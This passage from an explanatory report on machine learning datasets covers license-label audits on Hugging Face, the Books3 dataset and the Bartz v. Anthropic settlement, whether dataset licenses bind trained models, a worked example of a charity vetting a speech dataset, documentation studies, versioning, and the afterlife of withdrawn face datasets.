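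For the 2023 audit, people with legal and technical training looked up the license that each dataset's authors had given it. They then compared the results with the labels on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, a site that links research papers to their code. All the datasets were for fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a language model to particular tasks. The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in August 2024, as MIT News reported. Grouping its figures for Hugging Face shows two different kinds of error:

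| License the authors had chosen | Datasets | Label allows commercial use | Label forbids it | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows commercial use | 856 | 176 | 3 | 677 |
| Non-commercial or academic only | 432 | 122 | 93 | 217 |
| None found | 570 | 164 | 11 | 395 |

The most common error was a missing label on data that companies were free to use, which leads cautious practitioners to pass over useful material. The more dangerous error was labeling restricted data as open to commercial use, which happened to 122 of the 432 restricted datasets. Mahari and colleagues count a missing label as more permissive than a restriction, so they report a higher number of labels that were too permissive, 27% of all the datasets on Hugging Face.

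Obeying the licenses also limits the data available for commercial use. In the same study, restricted datasets covered 3.4 kinds of task on average, against 1.7 for commercially usable ones. Of the datasets released in 2023, 61% were restricted, compared with an average of 20% in earlier years. Part of this rise depends on the researchers' decision to count datasets made with OpenAI's models as non-commercial, because OpenAI's terms forbid using its output to build competing models. The figures are from 2023, and many license labels will have changed since.

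For the 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues collected records of about 365,000 datasets and 1.6 million models from Hugging Face, and searched GitHub for software that used the more popular models. They applied rules to decide whether two linked licenses conflict, and their result depends heavily on those rules. Under the European Union's compatibility rules, the share of model-to-application links in conflict fell from 35.5% to 3.2%.

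Most of the difference comes from use-restricted models in permissively licensed software, which account for 109,214 of the 128,568 conflicts. Without them, the rate would be 5.3%. The European rules don't account for the special terms of such licenses, so 3.2% is probably too low. But the higher rate may include some developers who did nothing wrong. An application's own code can be under MIT as long as the developer passes on the model's terms, and code that only downloads a model from Hugging Face might not distribute the model.

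The researchers estimate that choosing a different license would fix 78.0% of the conflicts between datasets and models, and 86.4% of those between models and applications. Relicensing cannot help when a commercial model was trained on data licensed only for non-commercial use, if the data's terms also apply to the model. The developer then has to find a different model.

*Permissive-Washing* checked whether works labeled with permissive licenses included the documents those licenses require. It covers MIT, Apache-2.0 and BSD-3-Clause, which all require people who pass on a work to include the license text and the copyright notice. Only 36 of the 1,015 datasets included the license text, and only 23 included both the text and a notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications. Large organizations did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most followed organizations on Hugging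 Face, seven had both.

The researchers argue that a missing license text makes the permission ambiguous and could leave later users with no license. That may overstate the danger when the owner chose the label, because an owner who marks a dataset "MIT" has plainly invited people to use it and would probably struggle to sue someone who did. The missing documents matter more when someone other than the owner uploaded the data, because practitioners then have no evidence that the owner agreed to anything. The audit also counted only full texts, so a dataset page with only a link to the license would have failed.

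In the July 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues traced license labels from dataset to application and found that restrictions seldom survive. The dataset had share-alike terms in 15,678 chains, but the application carried a share-alike label in only 739 of them (4.7%). Permissive labels survived 95.1% of the time. Habit partly explains the difference, since most developers label their software permissive whatever went into it. These figures also cover only labels, not whether applications comply with the license. Permissive licenses require attribution, but *Permissive-Washing* found that applications had kept the model's copyright notice in only 121 of the 2,104 cases where there was one.

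A few popular datasets, one-tenth of those without a license, account for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a declared license was trained on unlicensed data. The audit traced 243 models to ImageNet-1K, a widely used part of ImageNet, and 208 of them declare a license. If the owners of a few such datasets published clear terms, they could resolve the uncertainty for thousands of applications, though developers might not like the terms.

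The audit covers only models whose publishers declare their training data. These make up about 7% of the models on Hugging Face, and most are popular. The audit tracks labels, which do not establish anyone's legal position. It also counts "other" as no license, although some authors choose it because they wrote their own terms.

Counting chains also gives extra weight to models with many sources and many users. With 21 datasets and 1,656 applications, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone could account for up to 34,776 chains, or 15% of the total. The 62.3% therefore does not mean that 62.3% of models have an unlicensed source.

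According to Jewitt and colleagues, nobody has built a tool that traces licenses from a dataset on Hugging Face to an application on GitHub. AI agents like the ones Li and colleagues used could do much of the tracing, but the agents would still depend on publishers to name their sources somewhere, unless the law requires a company to disclose them.

### Books3 and the Anthropic case

Books3 was a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate site. Jewitt and colleagues report that it circulated labeled with an MIT license, although the books' owners had given no permission. A Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023. By then several companies had used it to train models, which they released under their own licenses. A practitioner who read those licenses would not have learned about the pirated books.

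One of the companies was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, an Anthropic cofounder downloaded Books3 in early 2021, knowing that its books were pirated. Anthropic later took at least five million copies of books from LibGen and at least two million from PiLiMi, both pirate libraries. It also bought millions of printed books and scanned them. Three writers sued the company in 2024 (*Bartz v. Anthropic*).

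In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train models was fair use, as was its scanning of books it had purchased, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Whether Anthropic could lawfully keep a copy of a novel therefore depended on where it got the copy. Alsup left open whether a company could download pirated books, train on them and delete them at once. *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) quotes a passage in which he calls such piracy "irredeemably infringing" but says he did not need to decide the case on that rule, because Anthropic had kept its copies.

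Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion before trial. A trial could have brought damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Reuters in *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). The US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement on July 20, 2026. It covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each before costs and fees, according to the court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). By April, owners had filed claims for 91.3% of the works.

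The payments do not cover Books3. In the *Order on Class Certification* (2025), Alsup admitted only the owners of books from LibGen and PiLiMi to the class. The law firm Benesch explains that Books3 had more incomplete files and less information about each book, so identifying titles and authors might have been too difficult. Poor records thus kept some owners out of the class, but many popular titles were in all three collections, so their owners could claim through the other two.

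The settlement also does not license future use. The owners gave up claims about Anthropic's past copying and training, but kept any claims about its models' outputs and its conduct from August 25, 2025. Anthropic agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, and certified that it had not used them in any commercial model, according to Lieff Cabraser, one of the authors' law firms, in *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025).

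The case shows that a practitioner cannot rely on a dataset's license if the person who attached it had no right to grant it. Jewitt and colleagues warn that developers who build on a model trained on pirated books inherit the risk of having to remove or relicense it. But the rulings concerned a company that downloaded the books itself, and did not address the legal position of someone who only downloaded a finished model.

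### Whether a dataset's license binds a model

A company that trains a model on a share-alike dataset may want to sell the model under its own terms. The law is unsettled on whether the dataset's license also applies to the model. If it does, the company may have to offer the model under share-alike terms as well.

One argument that a dataset's license applies to a model trained on the data rests on the copyright owner's exclusive right to make adaptations. If a trained model counts as an adaptation of its training data, the company that trained it needs the owner's permission and must accept the owner's conditions. The argument is stronger if the model has memorized the data, because whoever distributes the model then also distributes copies of the data. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup assumed for the sake of his ruling that Anthropic's models contained compressed copies of the books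 they were trained on.

However, a license is a permission, and someone who does not need permission does not need to meet its conditions. If training is fair use, copyright law does not require the company to follow the share-alike clause. The company can also argue that a model contains statistical patterns and is no more an adaptation of the data than a grammar book is of the novels its author read. The dataset's author may also own little of what is in it. Someone who compiles web pages may have some rights in the selection, but none in the pages.

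*Bartz* favors the company, but less than it first appears, because the case concerned books written for people to read. Training a model used them for a very different purpose, which helps a claim of fair use. Two years earlier, Mahari and colleagues argued that the claim is weaker for datasets made for machine learning. SQuAD's questions, for instance, exist to train and test models, so a company that trains on them is using them for their original purpose.

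The ruling also describes software that filtered what Claude's users received, and the writers did not allege that any copies of their books got through. Someone who publishes a model for download cannot control what its users receive in this way. Other American courts have ruled differently on different facts. *Permissive-Washing* cites *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, in which the court rejected fair use for a product that arguably competed with the source of its training data, and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which Meta won in part.

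Dataset authors can also restrict use by contract. A practitioner who accepts written terms to get the data may have to follow them even if copyright law would have allowed the training. But a contract usually binds only the people who agreed to it. OpenAI's ban on using its output to build competing models applies to its customers. It is much less clear whether the ban applies to someone else who finds a customer's dataset on Hugging Face. The question affects many practitioners, since about 12% of the datasets in the 2023 audit had annotations made with OpenAI's models.

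The argument that a dataset's license terms bind a model trained on it is therefore strongest when the authors wrote the examples themselves for training, stated their terms for models, and gave the data directly to a practitioner who accepted those terms. It is weakest for a collection of other people's web pages that has been redistributed several times. Most datasets fall between these cases. A company that plans to sell a model trained on one of them would be wise to assume the terms apply, or to ask the author for a separate license.

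## Judging whether an existing dataset suits a new use

A practitioner who has permission to use a dataset still has to check whether it suits the task, because people often use datasets for purposes other than the ones they were made for. Koch and colleagues measured how often this happens in papers from 2015 to 2020 listed on Papers with Code. They grouped the papers by task, such as face recognition or translation, and calculated the share of each group's dataset uses that involved a dataset from another task. The median share was 57.8% across all tasks, 71.9% for computer vision tasks and 27.4% for language processing tasks.

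Reusing a dataset for a new task often makes sense. A model trained on a large collection of photographs, for example, can recognize edges and textures that help with many other tasks. But *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* warns that reuse raises the risk of inappropriate use. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* gives the example of a NIST face recognition test that contains data from an archive of Mexican visas. Researchers have used it to evaluate face recognition in general, although a program that does well on these pictures may do worse on pictures of other people.

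### Checking the data against the new use

Suppose a charity runs a telephone helpline for people over 65 and wants software to transcribe the calls. It finds the bus company's speech dataset, which contains recordings of 669 people from two regions. The speaker list has an age column, but it is empty because the bus team never asked speakers their age.

As with a new dataset, the charity should write its requirements before examining the data, so that it doesn't fit them to what it finds. It should also decide whether it wants the data for training or testing. Training data can have odd gaps as long as the model works well on real calls. Test data has to resemble real calls closely for the charity to tell whether the model works.

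The charity hopes to do both. Besides a suitable license and consent, it settles on three requirements:

- at least 100 speakers over 65
- at least 100 speakers from region B whose recordings have no echo
- transcription errors in fewer than 3% of recordings

The charity then checks the documentation against these requirements and notes the source of each answer. According to the datasheet, 201 speakers come from region B, and 132 of them recorded in an echoing hall. That leaves 69, which is 31 short of the second requirement. The charity can confirm this from the speaker list, whereas it could not verify a vague assurance of quality. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) similarly checks whether the documentation of 16 evaluation resources states the assumptions that matter to users and lets readers inspect them.

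Practitioners can also misread documentation. Longjohn and colleagues describe the BUPA Liver Disorders dataset, which contains people's blood test results and how much alcohol they drank. Its creators intended it for predicting alcohol consumption from the blood tests. The last column only divides the rows into training and test data, but the documentation did not explain this clearly, and many highly cited papers treated that column as the value to predict. Descriptions that hosting sites generate automatically also need checking. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) found that some of these descriptions labeled identification numbers as text, and that others were empty for data such as heart recordings.

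The charity therefore tests a sample. Each speaker made 20 recordings, which probably share the same faults, so the charity takes one recording from each of 200 randomly chosen speakers, half of them from region B. Two people compare the recordings with their transcripts and find no errors. If 3% of all recordings had errors, the chance of finding none in 200 would be 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, so the dataset passes. The charity would have learned very little from checking only 20 recordings, because it would have had a 54% chance of finding no errors even if 3% of the recordings had them.

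| Requirement | Where the charity looked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 speakers from region B without an echo | Datasheet, speaker list | Failed: only 69 |
| Errors in fewer than 3% of recordings | Random sample of 200 | Passed: no errors |
| 100 speakers over 65 | Speaker list, with no ages | Untestable |

### When a requirement is untestable

The charity doesn't know whether 3 or 300 of the speakers are over 65. If it wrote "failed" in the last row, a colleague might conclude that the dataset contains few older people, which the charity has no evidence for. The two results also call for different responses. When a requirement fails, the charity knows what is missing, in this case 31 speakers from region B, but when a requirement is untestable, it has to find more information before it can rely on the requirement being met.

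The next step is to ask the dataset's author, if the practitioner can find one. Only 30% of the dataset pages in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* gave the owner's contact details. Longjohn and colleagues want hosting sites to require a named contact, ideally one of the people who created the data. It also helps to set a deadline for replies. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) requested data by sending the same email to all of a paper's authors, and eventually excluded the dataset if nobody replied.

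The charity should ask something specific, such as how many speakers were over 65 and which ones. Suppose the bus team contacts its speakers and 520 of the 669 reply, including 62 who were over 65 when they made the recordings. Any of the other 149 might also have been over 65, so the true number is between 62 and 211. The charity still can't tell whether the dataset meets its requirement of 100, but it now has 62 older speakers for a first test of its software. For each speaker who agrees, the bus team only has to share whether they were over 65, not their date of birth.

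If the bus team doesn't answer, guessing ages from the voices would distort the charity's test. Listeners would pick out people who sound old, who may also be the hardest to transcribe, and would miss 70-year-olds with strong, clear voices. The charity could then underestimate how well the software works for its callers. Guessing would also create personal information about people who had not agreed to this.

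A better option is for the charity to record 100 of its own callers, with their consent, and use the recordings as a test set. It can then train one model with the bus company's dataset and another without it, and compare their mistakes on the test set. The charity will then know whether the dataset helps, even though it still won't know how old the bus company's speakers were.

Finally, the charity has to accept, repair or reject the dataset, and it can decide differently for different uses. It might accept the recordings for training, repair the shortage in region B by recording 31 more people, and reject the dataset for testing. Without a note of the decision, a colleague might assume that someone had checked the speakers' ages. The note could read: "June 4. Use for training only. The speakers' ages are unknown, and the bus team had not replied by May 30. Do not use these recordings to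 judge accuracy for callers over 65. Reconsider if the team supplies the ages."

The acceptable level of uncertainty depends on how much harm a mistake would cause. An inaccurate transcript does little harm if a volunteer corrects it. But if the software decided which callers needed an ambulance, the charity should not deploy it without a proper test on older callers, however good the rest of the data looked.

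### What dataset pages contain

For the completeness study, researchers at the Politecnico di Torino took the 25 most popular datasets on each of Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine repository, and checked whether each dataset's page contained particular pieces of information. A conference published the study in 2023, before it appeared online in 2025, so its results date from 2023 or earlier.

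| Information on the page | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| Tasks that people have already used the data for | 95% |
| Description of the examples | 92% |
| License or terms of use | 79% |
| Recommended uses | 62% |
| How the authors collected the data | 53% |
| How they sampled, cleaned or labeled it | 39% |
| Updates | 38% |
| When they collected it | 19% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| What happens to older versions | 0% |

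Very few datasets had more than half of the information the researchers looked for. Information about uses was the most complete, followed by the reasons for creating the dataset. Of the 38 datasets about people, only two had any information on whether those people had consented. The best-documented dataset was a collection of more than 300,000 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

Results for maintenance varied widely between sites because authors mostly fill in the fields a site provides. All the Hugging Face pages had information about updates, but no OpenML or UC Irvine pages did. Every page on those two sites stated a license, compared with 48% on Hugging Face. A hosting site can therefore improve documentation by adding a field to its upload form, at least for facts that are easy to state.

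The researchers read only each dataset's download page, so they counted information as missing even if it was in a paper. The scores therefore fairly reflect what a hurried practitioner sees, but understate what dataset authors have documented. The download page can also belong to a copy that someone else uploaded, as happens with medical datasets. The study covered only popular datasets, which are often old and may differ from the many that are rarely used.

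### Counting dataset cards

Two earlier counts covered all of Hugging Face. Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, found that 71.52% of the 6,758 datasets on the site in July 2022 had no dataset card. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, found card files for 58.2% of 24,065 datasets in March 2023. The share of datasets with documentation seems to have doubled in eight months, from about 28% to 58%.

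The share of datasets with a filled-in card hardly changed. It appeared to rise because the two groups counted differently. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues treated an empty card as no card, while the 58.2% includes 6,578 empty files. Without those, only 30.9% of the datasets in March 2023 had a card with any content. The number of documented datasets almost quadrupled, from 1,925 to 7,433, but the site grew nearly as fast.

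Even a filled-in card may not help much in deciding whether to reuse a dataset. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues read a random sample of 321 cards and found that 18% identified who had produced the source data and 12% identified who had labeled it. Yang and colleagues looked at the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards and found that discussion of social impact, biases and limitations together made up 2.1% of the text.

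More recent figures for the whole site cover tags, the short labels people use to filter search results. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 554,300 datasets in December 2025 and found language tags on 57,484, about a tenth. Many of the others may contain no language at all, but someone searching for speech in a particular language will probably miss some useful data. Because tags are separate from cards, this figure does not show whether the share of datasets with cards has risen since 2023. The weak spots in cards do seem to have persisted, as *AdaQE-CG* (2026) reports that they still cover structure and collection better than privacy, legal questions and limitations.

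### What conference papers disclose

Datasets with a published paper should be easier to judge, since their authors had to satisfy reviewers. Two studies from 2024 examined papers published in the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track from 2021 to 2023, before the conference introduced its current metadata rules.

*A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 238 papers. Of these, 136 (57%) used existing data, often describing its selection and filtering too vaguely for a reader to trace its source. Authors who collected data themselves usually explained their methods in detail, but 13 of the 41 papers that relied on online crowd workers did not name the platform, so a reader could not look into the working conditions.

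Finding the data and its license terms could also take some work. The most common host was a personal or laboratory website (44 papers), which often has no record of versions. Wu and colleagues had to use a search engine to find several of the datasets. Two-thirds of the papers gave the license in an appendix or supplement. The review reports both 36 and 30 as the number of papers with no license. Creative Commons licenses were the most common, and 72 papers used one that forbids commercial use. Only 96 papers (40%) discussed ethics or possible harm.

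In *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) drew up an 18-element rubric based on how archivists and librarians look after data, and applied it to 60 datasets. They refined the rubric on the first 30, so the results come from the last 30. Two reviewers judged each dataset against a minimum standard. The best dataset met 86% of the standard and the worst met 39%. Every dataset passed on its purpose and its suitability for that purpose, and 93% passed on collection, processing and labeling.

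No dataset met the criteria for stating its authors' perspective or measuring its environmental impact. A practitioner may not need either element to decide whether the data suits a new use. Excluding both, the scores would range from about 44% to 97%, so the best-documented dataset covered nearly everything else. The gap between good and bad documentation would be just as wide.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also report that documentation did not improve. The median score fell from 78% for datasets published in 2021 to 61% for those published in 2023, and the share with a datasheet or similar document fell from 80% to 50%. But they reviewed only ten datasets from each year, so the fall from 80% to 50% is a difference of three datasets. In the larger review by Wu and colleagues, the share of papers with a datasheet was 48% in 2021, 62% in 2022 and 53% in 2023, which suggests it stayed at around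 half.

Other venues seem to ask for less. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compared papers in data journals with 232 from the NeurIPS track. Limits on how far the data generalizes were discussed in 8.14% of the journal papers and 65.08% of the NeurIPS papers. Among papers on language datasets, 17.21% of the journal papers and 72.22% of the NeurIPS papers described the circumstances in which people had spoken or written. The difference may be partly because many scientists who publish in data journals don't have machine learning in mind.

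In a newer count, the 602 dataset papers that Arda and colleagues collected for CroissantMiner covered an average of 19.2 of the 30 fields in the Croissant format. More than 90% discussed limitations and use cases, but fewer than 25% covered missing data or gave the dates of collection. Papers on question-answering benchmarks covered the most fields, averaging 21.0, and those on robotics datasets covered the fewest, averaging 17.7. Missing data is among the subjects that authors are least likely to mention, so the charity's trouble with the empty age column is a common one.

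Reviewers who had trained with the rubric needed about an hour per dataset to read documentation this closely in the later rounds. A practitioner with ten candidates can save time by first eliminating most of them on one or two essential requirements.

### Whether well-documented datasets are better

A popular dataset with a long card still needs to be checked against the new use. In March 2023, the 30.9% of Hugging Face datasets with a non-empty card received 95.0% of all downloads. Among datasets with cards, 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded had every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those nobody had downloaded. Yang and colleagues present this as a correlation, which has several possible explanations.

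Good documentation may attract users. Popularity may also lead to documentation, because users ask questions and authors get tired of answering them one at a time. Someone other than the author may write the dataset card, and the recommended template includes a line thanking whoever added the dataset to the site. A well-known laboratory may also have the staff to write a good card and a name that attracts downloads.

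The 95.0% figure also depends heavily on a few very popular datasets. On average, a dataset with a card had about 43 times as many downloads as one without, but 82 datasets accounted for 80% of all downloads. Assuming all 82 had cards, the ratio for the remaining datasets falls to about 7. Downloads have remained concentrated since then. Wilson and colleagues found that the top 1% of datasets had received 87.3% of all downloads by December 2025.

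Yang and colleagues trained a language model to predict a dataset's downloads from its card. When they deleted the section on how to use the data, the predicted downloads fell by 1.85%. They conclude that such sections make datasets more popular, but the experiment shows only what the model had learned from existing cards, and popular datasets already had better cards. Someone could measure the effect on people by writing cards for a random half of a group of undocumented datasets and comparing the downloads afterward.

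Documentation may attract users, but it doesn't make the data good. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) argues that conference rules still mainly ask authors to describe their data. An author can answer every question honestly about a dataset full of errors. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) describes XTREMESPEECH, a dataset of extreme speech from four countries. Its documentation is exemplary, but agreement among labelers on the Kenyan data was only 0.13, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. People can reasonably disagree about what counts as extreme, so the labels are not necessarily wrong. But anyone building a filter for Kenya would want to know about the disagreement, and the documentation covers the collection as a whole. The charity could have the same problem if the bus company's transcripts were accurate overall but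 poor for older speakers.

Practitioners also cannot assume that earlier users have found the errors in a popular dataset. Longjohn and colleagues describe the German Credit dataset, a sample of bank customers' records that was released in 1994 and is used to train models to tell good credit risks from bad. Its documentation mixed up or misdescribed the categories of eight variables, including the customer's type of housing. Groemping worked out the correct meanings from older papers and donated a corrected dataset in 2019, 25 years after the original.

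## Versions, derivatives and withdrawal after release

Errors like those in the German Credit documentation can last for decades if nobody has the job of fixing them. Dataset authors can assign that job before release in a maintenance plan, the last of the five records that Hutchinson and colleagues propose.

### Planning the upkeep

The plan covers three kinds of work. Corrective maintenance fixes errors, such as a transcript in the bus company's speech dataset that gives the wrong street name. Adaptive maintenance keeps a dataset meeting its requirements as the world changes. If the bus company renames its stops, for example, callers will start using names that no recording contains. The team could catch this by listening to 50 recent calls each year and noting any names the dataset lacks. Preventive maintenance addresses problems before they occur. If only one person knows how to run the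 program that cuts up the recordings, a colleague should learn it before that person leaves.

Hutchinson and colleagues list the people a dataset's maintenance plan should involve: a maintainer, a funder, people who report errors, and people who contest the data, such as a speaker who wants her recordings removed. They offer no template for the plan. Maintainers need a way to edit single entries and whole batches. The plan should limit who can make edits, and the team should log every edit in a form that others can read and search.

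Upkeep also needs a budget. If it takes one person a day a month for five years, the team needs 60 days' pay, and should ask for it along with the money for the recordings. Hutchinson and colleagues argue that a team cannot afford to create a dataset if it can neither pay for the upkeep nor bear the risks of neglect. They don't expect volunteers to do the upkeep, because maintenance is among the least popular jobs in software and often has no visible result when it goes well.

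Software can check whether the items in a dataset are still available online. One curator told Zhao and Scheuerman about writing scripts to do this regularly. Such scripts suit collections of web links such as CommonPool, whose authors would otherwise depend on users to report missing pictures.

### Naming the exact version

Every correction to a dataset creates a new version, but the dataset's name does not show which version a practitioner used. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) recounts that ImageNet's creators removed over 600,000 images in 2019 after criticism of its labels for people, and blurred many faces in 2021. Two teams that both report using ImageNet may therefore have trained on different images.

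Practitioners have four main tools for identifying a version:

| Tool | What it does | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identifier, such as a DOI | Leads to the dataset's page even if the page moves | May lead to the latest version unless each version has its own |
| Changelog | Lists what changed, when and why | Depends on the author to write it |
| Checksum | Lets people confirm that their files are identical | Does not show what differs |
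| Pinned revision | Makes software fetch one fixed state of the dataset instead of the latest | Fails if the host deletes that state |

A checksum is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing one letter in a transcript produces a different string, so two people whose checksums match can be confident that they have the same file.

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) identifies each of its four training datasets by its revision on Hugging Face, such as 636a503 for peS2o, a collection of scientific papers. Gracia could not pass on one file, a list of retracted papers, so the study gives its checksum. Anyone who gets the list elsewhere can use the checksum to confirm that it is the same file.

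The charity from the previous section could follow this example by recording the speech dataset's name, version number, DOI, revision code and checksum, the download date, and which speakers it used. Few researchers were this careful when Peng and colleagues examined 38 face and person datasets in 2021. None of the datasets had a persistent identifier, and five had no name. Only six of 60 sampled papers gave a web address or other directions for finding the data. In 42 of 446 cases, Peng and colleagues could not tell which dataset a paper had used.

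Longjohn and colleagues suggest that hosting sites enforce versioning by assigning a new number whenever a file changes. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) recommends that every citation of a benchmark include the version number beside its name. It also proposes assuming that any model tested before a new version came out was tested on the old one. A later test date is weaker evidence of which version was used, because people keep using copies they already have.

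A dataset of image links needs a checksum for each image, since a website can replace an image without changing its address. LAION (2024), the nonprofit behind LAION-5B, calculated these checksums in early 2023 after researchers warned that attackers could plant false images this way. Practitioners can use the checksums to reject images that have changed, but not to recover images that have disappeared.

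### A correction that breaks a requirement

Suppose the bus team releases its recordings of 669 speakers as version 1.0, and 12 speakers from region B later withdraw their consent. The team removes their 240 recordings from the total of 13,380. Region B now accounts for 189 of the remaining 657 speakers, or 28.8%, so the dataset no longer meets its 30% requirement. Even one withdrawal from region B would have put the dataset below the requirement, with 200 of 668 speakers, or 29.94%.

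The team is 8.1 speakers short, so by the same formula as before, it can restore the share by recruiting 12 new ones. Leaving out 27 speakers from region A would also work, giving exactly 189 out of 630, but it would discard 540 good recordings.

Zhao and Scheuerman recommend planning for replacements at the design stage, for instance by holding back some of the data as a reserve. Twelve spare speakers from region B would have been enough here. Without them, the team should still delete the 240 recordings at once, and state in the changelog that the dataset fails a requirement until it finds new speakers:

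| Version | Change | Share from region B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | First release, with 669 speakers | 30.04% |
| 1.1 | Removed 240 recordings because 12 speakers withdrew consent. Fails the 30% requirement. | 28.8% |
| 1.2 | Added 12 new speakers from region B | 30.04% |

The changelog should also give the new number of region B speakers without an echo. The charity had counted on 69, and there may now be as few as 57.

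The charity still has version 1.0 on its computers. Other researchers need the same version to repeat its work exactly, which is a good reason to keep old versions available. *Data Integration*, part of a documentation guide by the nonprofit coalition Partnership on AI, warns that blocking access to old versions prevents people from comparing how systems perform on old and new data. Deleting them also makes it harder to study how a dataset has changed.

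But if the bus team kept version 1.0 online, it would go on distributing the voices of 12 people who had asked it to stop. The team held those recordings on the basis of consent, so deletion should take priority here. If version 1.1 had only corrected spelling, the team could have left version 1.0 online and marked it as outdated.

Earlier results can still be useful after recordings are deleted. The team can keep the old datasheet, changelog and checksums, because they contain no voice recordings. If the charity has saved its software's error count for each recording, it can recalculate its old scores without the 240 deleted recordings.

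The team cannot make the charity delete anything on its own computers. Partnership on AI points out that an author can honor a withdrawal in one place if people log in to use the data, but that this is much harder once they have downloaded it. Hutchinson and colleagues conclude that authors should control sharing tightly whenever people may need to contest the data. Tight control protects speakers but makes the data less open, and authors have to choose between the two before the first download.

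### Two face datasets that outlived their withdrawal

Peng and colleagues traced what happened to three influential datasets after release. From a list of 54 datasets of faces and people, they chose Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which dates from 2007, and the two most cited datasets whose authors had withdrawn them, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC. They then read 946 papers that cited these datasets or their derivatives to see which had used the data.

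Of the 41 derivatives identified, 35 were datasets and six were types of trained model. Twenty-one made new applications possible. One added masks to the faces in LFW so that programs could learn to recognize people who wore masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Seven added labels, including race, gender and "attractiveness". Derivatives could therefore expose the people in the pictures to risks that the original datasets had not posed.

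The researchers sampled about a fifth of the citing papers. In those published in 2020, the year after the withdrawals, they counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC, including uses of derivatives. This suggests roughly 270 and 365 uses across all citing papers from that year. Some of the projects had probably started before the withdrawals, but the counts also omit derivatives that the researchers did not find and any use outside published research.

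Data from withdrawn datasets was still easy to find. Luccioni and colleagues report that MS-Celeb-1M remained on two public archives, and that someone had uploaded it to one of them less than two months after Microsoft removed it. Peng and colleagues could not find the original DukeMTMC, but two derivatives still contained its images.

Practitioners also had little reason to think they should stop using the datasets. The MS-Celeb-1M website contained only filler text, and the DukeMTMC website no longer loaded. Microsoft told a newspaper that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologized in a student newspaper for violating the university's research ethics rules, but the project itself published no such explanation.

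MS-Celeb-1M's license disappeared with its website. The license had allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited people from distributing the dataset or its derivatives. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories that offered models trained on the dataset. Only three kept the non-commercial terms, and the other 18 had licenses that allow commercial use. Later audits found similar losses of license terms on a much larger scale.

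Developers who asked whether they could sell such models got no firm answer. A representative of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, said its lawyers considered the question subjective and there was no answer to publish. A representative of Keras, a similar toolkit, said a model generally has its own license rather than inheriting the dataset's, but advised people to consult a lawyer. Peng and colleagues describe their evidence of commercial use as anecdotal because companies seldom reveal what data they trained on.

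LFW stayed online, but its uses changed. Face recognition was still unreliable in the dataset's early years, and only three of the 38 results added to its website before 2014 came from commercial systems, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016. In 2019, the website gained a disclaimer that nobody should use LFW to show that a product was fit for sale, because it included too few people from many groups. A maintenance plan should therefore include regular checks on who is using the data, even when the data needs no corrections.

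### Copies that lose their documentation

Copies can also cause trouble when the original is still available. In *Copycats*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024) searched for versions of the ISIC datasets, which contain skin images used to train programs to detect melanoma. In May 2024, they found 640 related datasets on Kaggle and 27 on Hugging Face. The Kaggle datasets took up 2.35 terabytes, about 60 times the 38 gigabytes of the originals.

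Some of the 640 versions add something useful, such as outlines of the affected skin. But several that people had downloaded about 13,000 times lacked a license or any mention of the original source. Other medical datasets had similar problems. One person had uploaded a set of breast scans just as a backup, and a dataset called "ACDC lung" contained images of hearts.

Copies of medical image datasets often lack patient identifiers, which can make test results misleading. Suppose a patient has five images and a developer splits the dataset at random. Some of the five will probably end up in the training data and others in the test data, so the model can score well by recognizing the patient's skin instead of the disease. Developers can avoid this by keeping each patient's images in the same split, but only if they know which images belong to which patient.

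Corrections are unlikely to reach all these copies. If the ISIC team found a wrong diagnosis, it would have to contact the owners of hundreds of pages, many of whom may have lost interest. Kaggle gives datasets a usability score, but an owner can declare that a dataset will "never" be updated and still score highly.

### LAION-5B and its replacement

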